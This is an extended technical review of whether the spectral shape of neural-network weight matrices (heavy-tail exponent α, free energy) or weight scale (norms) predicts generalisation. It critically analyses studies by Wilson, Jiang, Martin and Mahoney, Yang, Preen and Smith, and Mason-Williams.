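A network with a single last-layer weight w shows how this is possible. Suppose the weight multiplies a feature of strength f and the correct output is 1, so an exact fit requires wf = 1. If the output may be off by a small amount δ, the weight may be off by δ/f, which equals δw. A weight of 10 therefore has ten times as much room for error as a weight of 1, because it multiplies a weaker feature. However, large weights are improbable under the prior, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/q. (The number q is the *prior precision*.) The solution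 volume is proportional to the room multiplied by the prior density, and minus its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

½qw² − ln w + ½ ln(2π/q).

With q = 1, this is 1.42 for a weight of 1, 3.23 for a weight of 0.1 and 4.32 for a weight of 3. The best features are those that need a weight of about the size that is typical under the prior.

For a last layer with m outputs, Wilson and colleagues obtain the corresponding formula

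F = (q/2m) Tr WᵀW − (1/2m) ln det WᵀW + ½ ln(2π/q).

The trace is the sum of the m eigenvalues, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of their logarithms. If A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the formula becomes

F = ½ (qA − ln G + ln(2π/q)).

The derivation assumes squared error, a network that fits its training targets exactly, and a last layer with the smallest weights that achieve this. It also assumes that the features vary in exactly as many independent directions as there are outputs. Wilson and colleagues point out that well-trained classifiers can come close to some of these conditions. Large language models typically do not fit their training data exactly, and they have more outputs than features. A second version of the formula covers that case, but its values are not strictly comparable between networks with different numbers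 of features.

The formula still contains the scale of the weights. Choosing the q that makes F smallest, which is 1/A, removes it:

F = ½ (1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G).

This is a pure shape measure derived from an actual solution volume. No other result so far comes as close to the inference in Martin and Mahoney's footnote.

### The direction of the effect

The ratio A/G is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, and uneven eigenvalues raise the free energy. For exact power laws, the effect looks like this:

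| Tail exponent α | A, for a tail starting at 1 | G | A/G | Added free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.1 | 11 | 2.48 | 4.43 | 0.74 |
| 2 | infinite | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

Heavier tails therefore mean smaller volumes, and the supposedly ideal exponent of 2 is the worst value in the table. This is the opposite of what heavy-tailed self-regularisation requires.

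The same ratio had the opposite effect on the volume of a basin, where uneven curvatures made the volume larger. Whether an uneven spectrum increases or reduces the volume depends on which average is held fixed. The basin comparison fixed the average curvature. Here a large weight goes with a weak feature, and so with a low curvature, which means this comparison fixes the average of a quantity that is roughly the reciprocal of the curvature.

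Wilson and colleagues nevertheless present a theorem in favour of heavy tails. It applies to the family of spectra with repulsion parameter κ and exponential fall-off rate β, when q is fixed and the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. They call the ratio κ/β the "scale-based heaviness" and prove that, for any given κ, the free energy is lowest at one particular value of this ratio. They also prove that this minimum free energy falls as κ increases.

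The first part is about scale. Changing β while κ stays fixed multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, so it doesn't change the spectrum's shape. The mean eigenvalue is proportional to κ/β, and the optimum is where that mean equals 1/q, which means the weights have the size expected under the prior.

The second part is about shape, but it favours lighter tails. When β is fixed, a larger κ does stretch the spectrum outwards, which is why Wilson and colleagues describe it as heavier. Along the line of best values, however, the mean is fixed, and a larger κ brings the eigenvalues closer together. These are the figures for a matrix with twice as many rows as columns:

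| κ | Variance ÷ squared mean | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.61 |
| Infinite (Marchenko–Pastur) | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| All eigenvalues equal | 0 | 1.42 |

Within the family, the Marchenko–Pastur curve, which is the spectrum of an untrained layer, has the lowest free energy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but reply that a network with random weights generally does not fit its training data, so the comparison should cover only networks that do. Among those, the free energy is lowest for the spectrum closest to the random one. This position is coherent, since fitting the data may require some tail. But it implies that a heavier tail raises the free energy, so the tail should be no heavier than fitting the data requires.

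They also compare their optimum with the special value α = 2. Their best heaviness is 1 under one normalisation and 2 under another. The match is not evidence for an ideal exponent, because heaviness measures scale and its value depends on a factor of two in its definition.

### Does the free energy track accuracy?

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with the test accuracy of public models, using image classifiers from the torchvision collection and language models from the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that lower free energy always goes with higher accuracy.

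| Models | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Torchvision, without the next two groups | −0.71 |
| Torchvision, with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 |
| Torchvision, vision transformers | 0.14 |
| Pythia (six models) | −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 (six models) | −0.77 |

The first result is the strongest because it covers many architectures and tests shape alone by using the best q for each model. Its sign means that more accurate networks had more even spectra in their last layers. Similarly, WeightWatcher's α had a correlation of +0.58 with accuracy in the same networks, so better models tended to have lighter tails.

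The measure failed in two groups of image networks. In the VGG networks, the correlation was +0.81, the reverse of the prediction. These networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen features during training, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that it keeps complex correlations from forming in the last layer. For vision transformers, they suspect that the split into features and a last layer is too crude. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and the figure of −0.71 was calculated without either group.

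The results for language models are weak evidence. If six models are ranked at random, a correlation at least as far from zero as Pythia's occurs about 18 per cent of the time, and one at least as far from zero as Qwen's about 10 per cent. The models in each family also differ greatly in size. Larger models are usually more accurate, so any property of the last layer that changes steadily with size would give a similar correlation.

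Wilson and colleagues also followed single networks through training, where the agreement looks much better. For two image networks, the correlations between free energy and test error were 0.93 and 0.98. But they set q using the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, which largely determines where the free energy is lowest. Suppose the mean eigenvalue is 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 over four epochs. If the test error is lowest at the third epoch, q is 1 and the scale-dependent part of the free energy is 1.31, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.60, so its minimum is at the third epoch by construction. If the test error were lowest at the second epoch, q would be 0.5 and the minimum would move there.

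Choosing the best q afresh at each epoch instead, which needs no test data, gave a very poor correlation for the image networks. Shape alone therefore did not track overfitting in these networks. The fits agree with this, since κ stayed nearly constant during training while κ/β fell, which means the weights were shrinking.

Pythia did better on this test, because both ways of choosing q worked. Its κ/β stayed close to the predicted optimum while κ rose and the test error fell. Under the model, its last-layer spectrum became lighter-tailed relative to its mean as it improved. This evidence is also limited, because anything that changes steadily during training correlates strongly with a steadily falling error.

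The formula is justified only for the last layer, but Wilson and colleagues also applied it to other layers. In ResNet50, an image network, every layer's free energy correlated above 0.9 with the test error during training, again with q chosen from the best epoch. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction for most of the matrices that control attention.

They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. Once the network had fitted these labels, the free energy of one of its layers had a correlation of 0.82 with the test loss. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, test accuracy cannot rise above chance, and the best possible prediction gives all ten classes equal probability. The changes in test loss must therefore come mostly from how confident the network is in its wrong answers, which depends heavily on the scale of its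 outputs.

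## Do shape measures predict test accuracy better than scale measures?

Neither kind of measure predicts better in every test. The tail exponent α, a shape measure, tends to predict better among networks that share an architecture and differ only in their training settings, while norms, which measure scale, tend to predict better when the depth changes. AlphaHat has the best-known successes, but it combines shape and scale, so its results don't show which of the two predicts better.

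### What a fair test needs

Any measure that changes steadily with a network's size can appear to predict its accuracy, as with the Pythia and Qwen models. A fair test must therefore control what varies among the networks.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained a collection of networks to compare how well different measures predict generalisation. They picked three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. Training one network per combination on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise help to predict generalisation.

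Each measure was scored with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares how the measure and the outcome order each pair of networks. τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If 80 of 100 pairs are in the same order and 20 are in the opposite order, τ is 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues' second score compares only networks that differ in a single setting, and averages τ over these comparisons. They calculated that a measure that captured depth perfectly and was random with respect to everything else would have an overall τ of 0.36 but a second score of only 0.11.

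Jiang and colleagues tried to predict the *generalisation gap*, which is test error minus training error, rather than test accuracy itself. Their networks made almost no training errors, so the gap was nearly the same as the test error. When training errors are more common, the two measures can rank networks differently. A network with 2 per cent training error and 10 per cent test error has a gap of 8 points, while one with 20 and 25 per cent has a gap of only 5 points despite its higher test error.

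If the norm bounds are a good guide, a larger norm should go with a larger gap, and τ should be positive.

| Measure | Overall τ | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm (sums over routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

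The spectral bound's correlation with the generalisation gap had the wrong sign for all seven settings. This may be partly because the bound multiplies the norms of all the layers, so it tends to grow with depth, and the deeper networks had smaller gaps. But τ was also −0.76 when only dropout changed, which depth cannot explain. The sharpness measure, which did best, depends on how much one can disturb the weights before the network starts making training errors. It is related to basin width and, unlike a norm, requires the training data. The study did not include α.

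A measure's average performance over many settings can hide failures in some of them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used 1.6 million comparisons to examine 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. Each measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

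### Surveys of public models

Early evidence for the spectral measures came from published networks that other people had trained. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, compared AlphaHat with the reported accuracy of more than 50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Smaller AlphaHat values should go with higher accuracy. By the figures they list, AlphaHat correctly ranks 27 of 28 pairs of VGG networks by accuracy, and 96 of 105 pairs of ResNets.

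They also report three families in which AlphaHat failed to predict accuracy. The clearest was FDMobileNet, where AlphaHat rose from 6.4 to 7.1, instead of falling, as accuracy rose from 44 to 65 per cent. They count one outlier among the 26 networks in eight other families, but their table contains at least one more. Of the two SqueezeNet networks, the slightly more accurate one has an AlphaHat of 2.55 and the other has 1.56.

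Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, extended the survey to hundreds of public models. For four series of image networks, they fitted a straight line between each measure and the reported accuracy. This table gives the typical error of the fit in percentage points, so lower is better:

| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | AlphaHat | α-norm |
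|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

(The original table counts six VGG networks, but the accompanying plot describes eight.)

The spectral norm did best on VGG and DenseNet, and AlphaHat did best on the two sets of ResNets. The differences are modest, and all four measures ranked the five ResNets and the four DenseNets perfectly, which is not hard with so few networks that differ mainly in depth. The table also doesn't separate shape from scale, because AlphaHat and the α-norm contain both. Martin and colleagues report that the plain average of α, which measures only shape, was worse at predicting trends as depth changed. They also advise caution in comparing α across very different architectures. Wilson and colleagues later made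 such a comparison and found the opposite relationship, with lighter tails in the more accurate networks.

α did better at identifying a poorly trained model. Martin and colleagues compared OpenAI's first GPT language model with GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers but learned from more and better text. The average log spectral norm was 1.72 in the older model and 2.54 in the better one, and AlphaHat was 7.0 and 9.6. Both measures therefore favoured the worse model. The average α was lower in GPT2-small, as heavy-tailed self-regularisation predicts, and none of its layers had an α above 6.

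Martin and colleagues call this "scale collapse". Some layers of a badly trained model have unusually small norms, so a norm-based measure gives the model too good a score. The explanation is reasonable, but a comparison of two models cannot show how often scale collapse happens.

### The contest networks

Unlike the public models, the networks from a 2020 contest on predicting generalisation included many of the same depth with different training settings, including some bad ones. Martin and Mahoney analysed 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 networks of another design trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Their tables sort the first set into six groups and the second into four, although their text also mentions four and three. The networks in each group have the same depth but differ in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

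This paper introduced the plain average of α as a measure of model quality after a preliminary look at the same networks. Because the contest data helped suggest the measure, they are not an independent test of it.

Both theories predict that smaller norms and smaller αs go with higher test accuracy, so τ should be negative. The table gives the average over the groups, with the range in brackets.

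| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.10) | −0.63 (−0.87 to −0.25) |
| Spectral norm | +0.61 (0.41 to 0.73) | +0.36 (0.01 to 0.60) |
| Frobenius norm | +0.07 (−0.30 to 0.58) | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.05) |
| Quality of the power-law fit (KS distance) | −0.22 (−0.82 to 0.18) | −0.66 (−0.87 to −0.25) |
| AlphaHat | +0.11 (−0.06 to 0.70) | −0.53 (−0.87 to −0.14) |

α had the predicted sign in all ten groups, and no other measure in the table did. The spectral norm had the wrong sign in all ten. This is the strongest evidence for shape in the contest data, and it agrees with the failure of the spectral bound in the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues.

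The advantage of α over the scale measures is smaller than the signs of the correlations suggest. In three groups α correlated only weakly with test accuracy (−0.10, −0.25 and −0.32). On CIFAR-10 the spectral norm had a stronger correlation than α (0.61 against −0.41), though in the opposite direction to the one the norm bounds predict. On SVHN the correlation for the Frobenius norm, also a scale measure, had the right sign and was nearly as strong as that for α.

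α and the spectral norm also overlap, because a heavier tail tends to have a larger maximum. In one CIFAR-10 group, the two measures ranked the networks in almost exactly opposite orders, with a τ of about −0.9. They contained nearly the same information there, and the only question was which theory had the sign right. In one SVHN group they were almost unrelated.

Many of the networks were probably overtrained. In four of the six CIFAR-10 groups and one of the SVHN groups, networks with higher training accuracy had clearly lower test accuracy. In two of these CIFAR-10 groups, ranking the networks from lowest to highest training accuracy predicted test accuracy slightly better than α did (|τ| of 0.54 and 0.60, against 0.52 and 0.51 for α), although this baseline requires the training data and α does not. The SVHN group with the best result for α (τ = −0.87) seems to contain only six networks,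 which would mean that α ordered 14 of 15 pairs correctly.

### Simpson's paradox

When Martin and Mahoney pooled the four SVHN groups, both trends reversed. Across all 54 networks, accuracy rose with α and fell with the spectral norm. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Four invented networks are enough to produce it:

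| Network | Test accuracy | α | Log spectral norm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow A | 90% | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Shallow B | 91% | 2.5 | 1.10 | 2.75 |
| Deep C | 94% | 4.0 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Deep D | 95% | 3.4 | 0.66 | 2.24 |

At each depth, the more accurate network has the smaller α and the larger norm. But both deep networks are more accurate than the shallow ones, and they have larger αs and smaller norms. So the more accurate network has the larger α and the smaller norm in four of the six pairs, and τ with accuracy is +0.33 for α and −0.33 for the norm. A researcher who saw only these pooled figures would conclude that the norm bounds were right and heavy-tailed self-regularisation was wrong.

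The product of α and the log norm, in the last column, is in perfect order. Between A and B, α falls by 17 per cent while the log norm rises by only 10 per cent, so the product falls. Between the two depths, α rises by about 35 per cent on average but the log norm falls by 40 per cent, so the product also falls. AlphaHat is a layer-by-layer version of this product, and Martin and Mahoney found that it removed the reversal on SVHN.

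They conclude that shape and scale have complementary roles: α captures the effect of training settings, and the norm captures large changes such as depth. The data support this better than the claim that shape alone is enough, because α ranked SVHN networks of different depths backwards. Someone who knows the depths can compare α within each depth and does not need the product.

Multiplication works only if the two changes have the right relative sizes. On CIFAR-10 the changes mostly cancelled. AlphaHat's τ was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups, and in the sixth it was 0.70 in the wrong direction.

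Rescaling the weights can also undo the correction. Multiplying every eigenvalue in the invented networks by 100 adds 2 to each log norm, and the products become 9.00, 7.75, 10.40 and 9.04. These products rank the networks in the same order as α alone, so the paradox returns. AlphaHat's success on SVHN therefore depends partly on how large the eigenvalues happened to be.

Martin and Mahoney hypothesise that shape and scale measures differ in this way because engineers control norms during training, directly or indirectly, especially when they change the depth, whereas nobody trained these networks to reach a particular α. They did not test this hypothesis.

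### Translation models and public language models

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), including Martin and Mahoney, ran a larger test on language models in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. They trained 360 networks to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, width, depth and number of training sentences (from 160,000 to 2.56 million). They compared 28 measures with the BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with human translations.

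Large language models rarely fit all their training data, so the generalisation gap can be misleading. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each measure against both the BLEU score on new sentences and the gap between training and test scores. For each network, they calculated rank correlations across training epochs. The measures they class as shape were better at tracking the test score, while most scale measures were better at tracking the gap. Choosing a model by its norm can therefore be a mistake even when the norm predicts the gap as theory says it should, because a smaller gap does not guarantee a better translation.

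The measure with the highest median correlation with BLEU, ahead of α, was the rate k of an exponential distribution, with density proportional to e^(−kλ), fitted to the large eigenvalues λ. The corresponding rate in a power law with an exponential cut-off came second. Yang and colleagues class both as shape measures, but both change when the weights are multiplied by a constant. For example, suppose the tail starts at 1 and contains the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. They average 1.74 above the start, so the fitted exponential rate is 1/1.74, or 0.57. If the eigenvalues and the start of the tail are all ten times larger, the rate drops to 0.057.

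The exponential rate therefore measures scale inversely, since a lower rate means larger eigenvalues. Its success suggests that larger weights went with better translations in these runs. That would also explain why larger ordinary norms went with higher BLEU scores, when in theory smaller norms should.

Yang and colleagues considered but rejected reversing the sign of the norms, because the correlation runs the other way in other collections of models. The same concern applies to the exponential rate. Two measures that are independent of scale also did well, namely the exponent of the power law with a cut-off and the quality of that fit. Shape therefore did contain useful information about these models, although not all the measures labelled as shape measures reflect shape alone.

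Several conditions limit the result:

- **Tuning.** For each amount of data, Yang's team selected the best learning rate and depth. Among these tuned models, smaller values of the shape measures went with better translations. Among badly tuned models the relationship could reverse, and finding the best settings required the BLEU scores that the measures are supposed to replace.
- **Extreme learning rates.** When the team added models trained with very high learning rates, Simpson's paradox appeared again, this time in the shape measures.
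- **Amount of data.** Norm bounds normally divide the norm by the square root of the number of training examples. With this correction, the scale measures improved greatly when the amount of data varied, and the shape measures performed about as well without it.
- **Width.** Stable rank did badly when the width varied, because wider matrices tend to have a higher stable rank whatever the quality of the model.

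They also examined 51 public language models, including versions of BERT and GPT2. They assumed that the larger models in each series were better and checked whether the measures gave the same ranking. The shape measures again beat the scale measures, except for stable rank, but none had a particularly strong correlation.

A set of 24 small BERT models, with six depths and four widths, helps to explain why. The quality of the power-law fit with a cut-off correctly ranked wider and deeper models higher. The rate from the same fit also ranked wider models higher, but it wrongly ranked deeper models lower. Among the public models, measures based on a plain power law did better than those with a cut-off, which had been among the best for the translation models. A user would therefore have to know in advance which shape measure suits their models.

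### Tests by other researchers

A theory of spectra may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict accuracy from weights. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained programs on 120,000 small image networks to predict a network's accuracy. Given only simple statistics of the weights, these programs ranked networks with an R² above 0.98. They could also rank networks trained on a dataset absent from their own training data. Such a program has to learn from many networks of known accuracy, whereas α can be computed without any. But if simple statistics predict accuracy this well, a correlation between α and accuracy is weak evidence for the physics behind α.

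Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, studied how the variety of the training data affects weight spectra. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, on four image collections. In different runs they used dropout, weight decay or data augmentation, which adds variety by altering the training images. They compared the changes in each layer with those in a run without these methods.

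The two norms differed between the methods, but the differences in α and matrix entropy were not statistically significant. Weight decay reduced the Frobenius norm in every layer, while dropout and augmentation raised it in the early layers and lowered it in the later ones. This comparison favours scale measures, because weight decay directly shrinks the weights.

More varied data, as measured in the model's own representation of the images, went with higher accuracy, lower norms and a lower α. Both theories predict this, so the result favours neither. More varied data also went with higher matrix entropy, which means more even eigenvalues, although a lower α is supposed to indicate a heavier, less even tail. Both can happen at once because α describes only the tail of the spectrum, while entropy describes all of it. Since α and entropy measure different aspects of shape, a claim that shape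 predicts accuracy is incomplete without naming the measure used.

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for a way to tell from a network's weights whether it reveals its training data. In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. The strongest attacks require training dozens of comparison networks, so a measure that needs only the weights would save a lot of computation. Preen and Smith trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of numerical data, varying the depth, width, learning rate and weight decay.

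| Rank correlation | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank and test accuracy | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Log α-norm and test accuracy | −0.22 | 0.44 |
| Stable rank and overall attack success | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| α and overall attack success | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Generalisation gap and overall attack success | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Neither stable rank nor the log α-norm would have been a reliable guide to accuracy here. Heavy-tailed self-regularisation associates a low stable rank with good generalisation, but the more accurate networks had a higher one. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank mainly reflected the size of the networks, a problem Yang and colleagues also met when they varied the width. The log α-norm had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on one dataset and a moderate positive one on the other.

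α predicted privacy risk better than its correlation with overall attack success suggests. Preen and Smith also counted how many training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand records from outside the training set. By this measure, networks with a smaller α were somewhat more vulnerable on both datasets, with correlations of −0.36 and −0.37. In pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk network, α correctly identified the high-risk one about 75 per cent of the time on each dataset. The generalisation gap did so 79 per cent of the time on Volkert but was no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. These results come from small networks and a single type of attack, but they imply that heavier tails, though desirable under the theory, may reduce privacy.

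## Does spectral shape cause good generalisation or only accompany it?

A correlation between α and accuracy does not show that one causes the other, because good training settings could separately lower α and the error. Testing whether heavy tails help requires changing the spectrum while holding everything else fixed, then measuring the accuracy.

In a ReLU network, rescaling the hidden units one at a time can change a layer's α without changing any of the network's outputs, and therefore without changing its error. So α does not cause a finished network's accuracy. Heavy-tailed layers could still lead to better functions during training. Or α could be a symptom of good training, in which case it would be useful for diagnosis, but targeting it directly would not help.

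### Resetting one layer at a time

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that α has no causal role. They presented an early version in a workshop paper, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025), and later expanded it into a much longer paper. Their theorem about rescaling whole layers applies to the norms but not to α, so they tested α by experiment.

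The experiments build on the known finding that some layers of a trained network can lose everything they learned with little harm. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested two interventions on each layer of 100 networks trained on the MNIST digits. *Resetting* a layer returns its weights to their values before training, and *randomising* it draws new weights from the distribution used for initialisation. The networks had five hidden layers of 512 units and an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent.

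| Layer | α after training | Points lost when reset | Points lost when randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 (output) | 3.8 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Randomising any layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while resetting layers 3 to 5 lowered it only slightly. Both changes spread α over a wide range, mostly far above 6. Averaged over the layers, the rank correlation between the new α and the new accuracy was −0.05.

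The design more or less guaranteed that result. A reset layer and a randomised layer are both random matrices from the same distribution, so their αs differ only by chance, though sometimes by a lot. In the study's sample of 10,000 untrained layers, α ranged from 3.5 to 57, and about 17 per cent of the values fell between 2 and 6. A reset layer works because the other layers learned to use its particular random weights, and the spectrum contains no information about that. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave randomised layers the signs of the starting weights but kept the new magnitudes, accuracy partly recovered, which is some evidence for this explanation.

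The experiment therefore shows that a good α is not enough for good generalisation. Rotating a trained layer's inputs at random would show the same thing, since it preserves every eigenvalue but scrambles what the layer computes. However, heavy-tailed self-regularisation is a theory about networks trained in the ordinary way, which doesn't involve replacing layers with random ones afterwards.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion, that a good network can have a bad α, because a network still works after one of its layers is reset, even though the reset layer has a high α. But the network no longer computes the same function. With layer 3, 4 or 5 reset, it agreed with the original on 96 to 97 per cent of test images. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 to 1.9 points, and since the original network made errors on only 3.2 per cent of images, it made 44 to 60 per cent more errors.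 Mason-Williams and colleagues call resetting a reparametrisation, but unlike rescaling, it preserves the function only approximately, and only in some layers of some networks.

In these networks, α did not identify the layers that mattered, however one interprets the resets. A defender of the theory could argue that a layer that can be reset with little loss of performance has probably learned very little, and that its high α after the reset reflects this. But the first column of the table shows that layers 3 to 5 had αs of 4.1 to 4.2 *before* they were reset, well inside the range that is supposed to indicate a well-trained layer. The layer whose reset hurt performance most had the highest α of all. Its elongated shape (784 × 512) probably accounts for some of that, but the four square layers had almost identical αs, and resetting them reduced performance by anywhere from 1.4 to 6.3 points.

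### Randomising layers in larger models

The team repeated the test on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet34 and a vision transformer, and on two sizes of GPT-2, randomising each layer ten times. The rank correlations between α and accuracy were 0.01, −0.04, −0.04 and −0.13. The data can also be used to compare how often the network kept its accuracy, to within 10 per cent of the original, when the altered layer's α was between 2 and 6 and when it was outside that range.

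| Model | Accuracy kept, α between 2 and 6 | Accuracy kept, α outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet34 | 0% | 2% |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-2 | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 97% |

The paper lists these figures as true and false positive rates for α. They fit its other counts only if the labels for prediction and outcome were swapped, so the table here switches them back. For each of the last three models, the middle column is based on only seven to 12 cases. Again, the comparison is between random layers and other random layers, so there was little for α to detect.

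Some of these changes altered the function much less than the MNIST resets did. Randomising one of the transformer's main attention matrices lowered its score by an average of 1.3 points, from 79.1, and left that layer with an α of about 18. In GPT-2 Large the corresponding drop was 0.3 points, from 43.9, with an α of about 23. These are good networks with a layer that looks untrained by its α, so good performance does not require a good α in every layer.

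This evidence gives less reason to fault the mean α of a whole model. GPT-2 Large has 145 measured layers with a mean α of 4.0. Raising one layer's α from 4 to 23 moves the mean by only 0.13, so someone judging the model by its mean α would correctly predict almost no change. Resetting a single layer did more damage in Pythia-1B, whose starting weights are public. It lowered performance by 5 to 14 points on average, depending on the type of layer. But every reset layer had an α above 6, so α at least correctly indicated damage.

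### Training with the spectrum held fixed

A more direct test is to fix the spectrum at a chosen shape and train everything else. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations that set the layer's output and input directions, and Σ contains the *singular values*, the square roots of the eigenvalues in the weight spectrum. If training can adjust U and V but not Σ, the network can learn while α stays fixed.

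Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with every α fixed between 2 and 6, ten with α between 10 and 12, and ten between 18 and 20. All three groups reached about 90 per cent accuracy. They conclude that an α between 2 and 6 neither causes good performance nor is required for it.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the three groups probably had nearly the same spectrum. As the paper describes the method, the singular values came from random starting layers whose fitted α happened to fall in the desired range. Large square random matrices all have the same Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, which runs from 0 to 4 when the entries have variance 1. The fitted α depends mostly on where the program decides that the tail begins:

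| Start of the tail | Eigenvalues in the tail, out of 512 | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 9.4 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 19 |

One random spectrum can therefore produce all three groups. None of them needed to have a heavy tail, so their equal accuracy is good evidence that α is unreliable for random layers, but very little evidence of what heavy tails do.

All three groups also did much worse than normal networks, with error rates of about 10 per cent compared with 3 per cent. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the fixed singular values, which they say strongly restricted learning. If so, being able to change the spectrum helps a network learn, even if no particular value of α does.

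An experiment in their appendix is more convincing. They set every singular value to 1, which gives a flat spectrum with no tail, and then let training adjust different parts of the matrices. Each figure is an average over ten networks.

| Parts that training could change | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% |
| U only | 93.2% |
| V only | 94.9% |
| U and V | 95.5% |
| U and singular values | 96.5% |
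| V and singular values | 97.4% |
| Everything | 97.5% |

A network with no heavy tail in any layer classified 95.5 per cent of the digits correctly, so most of the learning on this task happens in the directions, without heavy tails. When the spectrum was also free to move, with nothing else changed, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, which removed 44 per cent of the remaining errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues call improvements of this size marginal, but the reduction in errors is substantial.

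The networks in the last row ended with a mean α of about 34, even though they were slightly more accurate than the 100 ordinary networks with αs near 4. They are a better counterexample to heavy-tailed self-regularisation's 2-to-6 rule than any of the resets, because nobody altered them after training. Their α did fall steadily as they learned, from about 249 after one pass through the data, which is the direction the theory predicts.

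It is also odd that networks with a flat fixed spectrum reached 95.5 per cent when those with a random fixed spectrum reached only 90. Scale may explain the gap. With the usual starting weights, a typical singular value in a 512 × 512 layer is about 0.58, and six such layers shrink a signal roughly 27 times more than six layers with singular values of 1. A network with a fixed spectrum can't correct this. The two experiments may also have differed in other settings, so this explanation is a guess.

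### Does training inherit its α?

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the usual starting weights partly explain why so many good networks have an α between 2 and 6, a pattern that needs explaining if α doesn't cause good performance. They raised the singular values of random starting layers to various powers, which flattens the spectrum for powers below 1 and stretches it for powers above 1, and trained 410 networks from these modified weights. Networks that started with a higher α tended to finish with a higher one. Many of the fits used fewer than 50 eigenvalues, and the relationship became clearer when those fits were excluded.

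The details fit a mixture of inheritance and learning. Networks whose αs started above 6 learned the task, and their αs drifted down towards the usual range. Heavy-tailed self-regularisation describes this drift, and Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that their results could count as further evidence for the theory. But they reject the idea that the drift causes the accuracy.

Networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to learn, and their α did not change. This is a causal effect of spectral shape, but here heavy tails hurt learning. Raising the singular values to the power p divides α − 1 by p, so turning an α of 9 into an α of 2 takes a power of 8. In a random square matrix, the median singular value is about 40 per cent of the largest. Raising the singular values to the eighth power reduces that to 0.07 per cent, so the layer passes on a few directions and blocks almost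 everything else. Training can align a layer's strong directions with something useful, but in an untrained layer this has not happened yet, so an α of 2 is a handicap.

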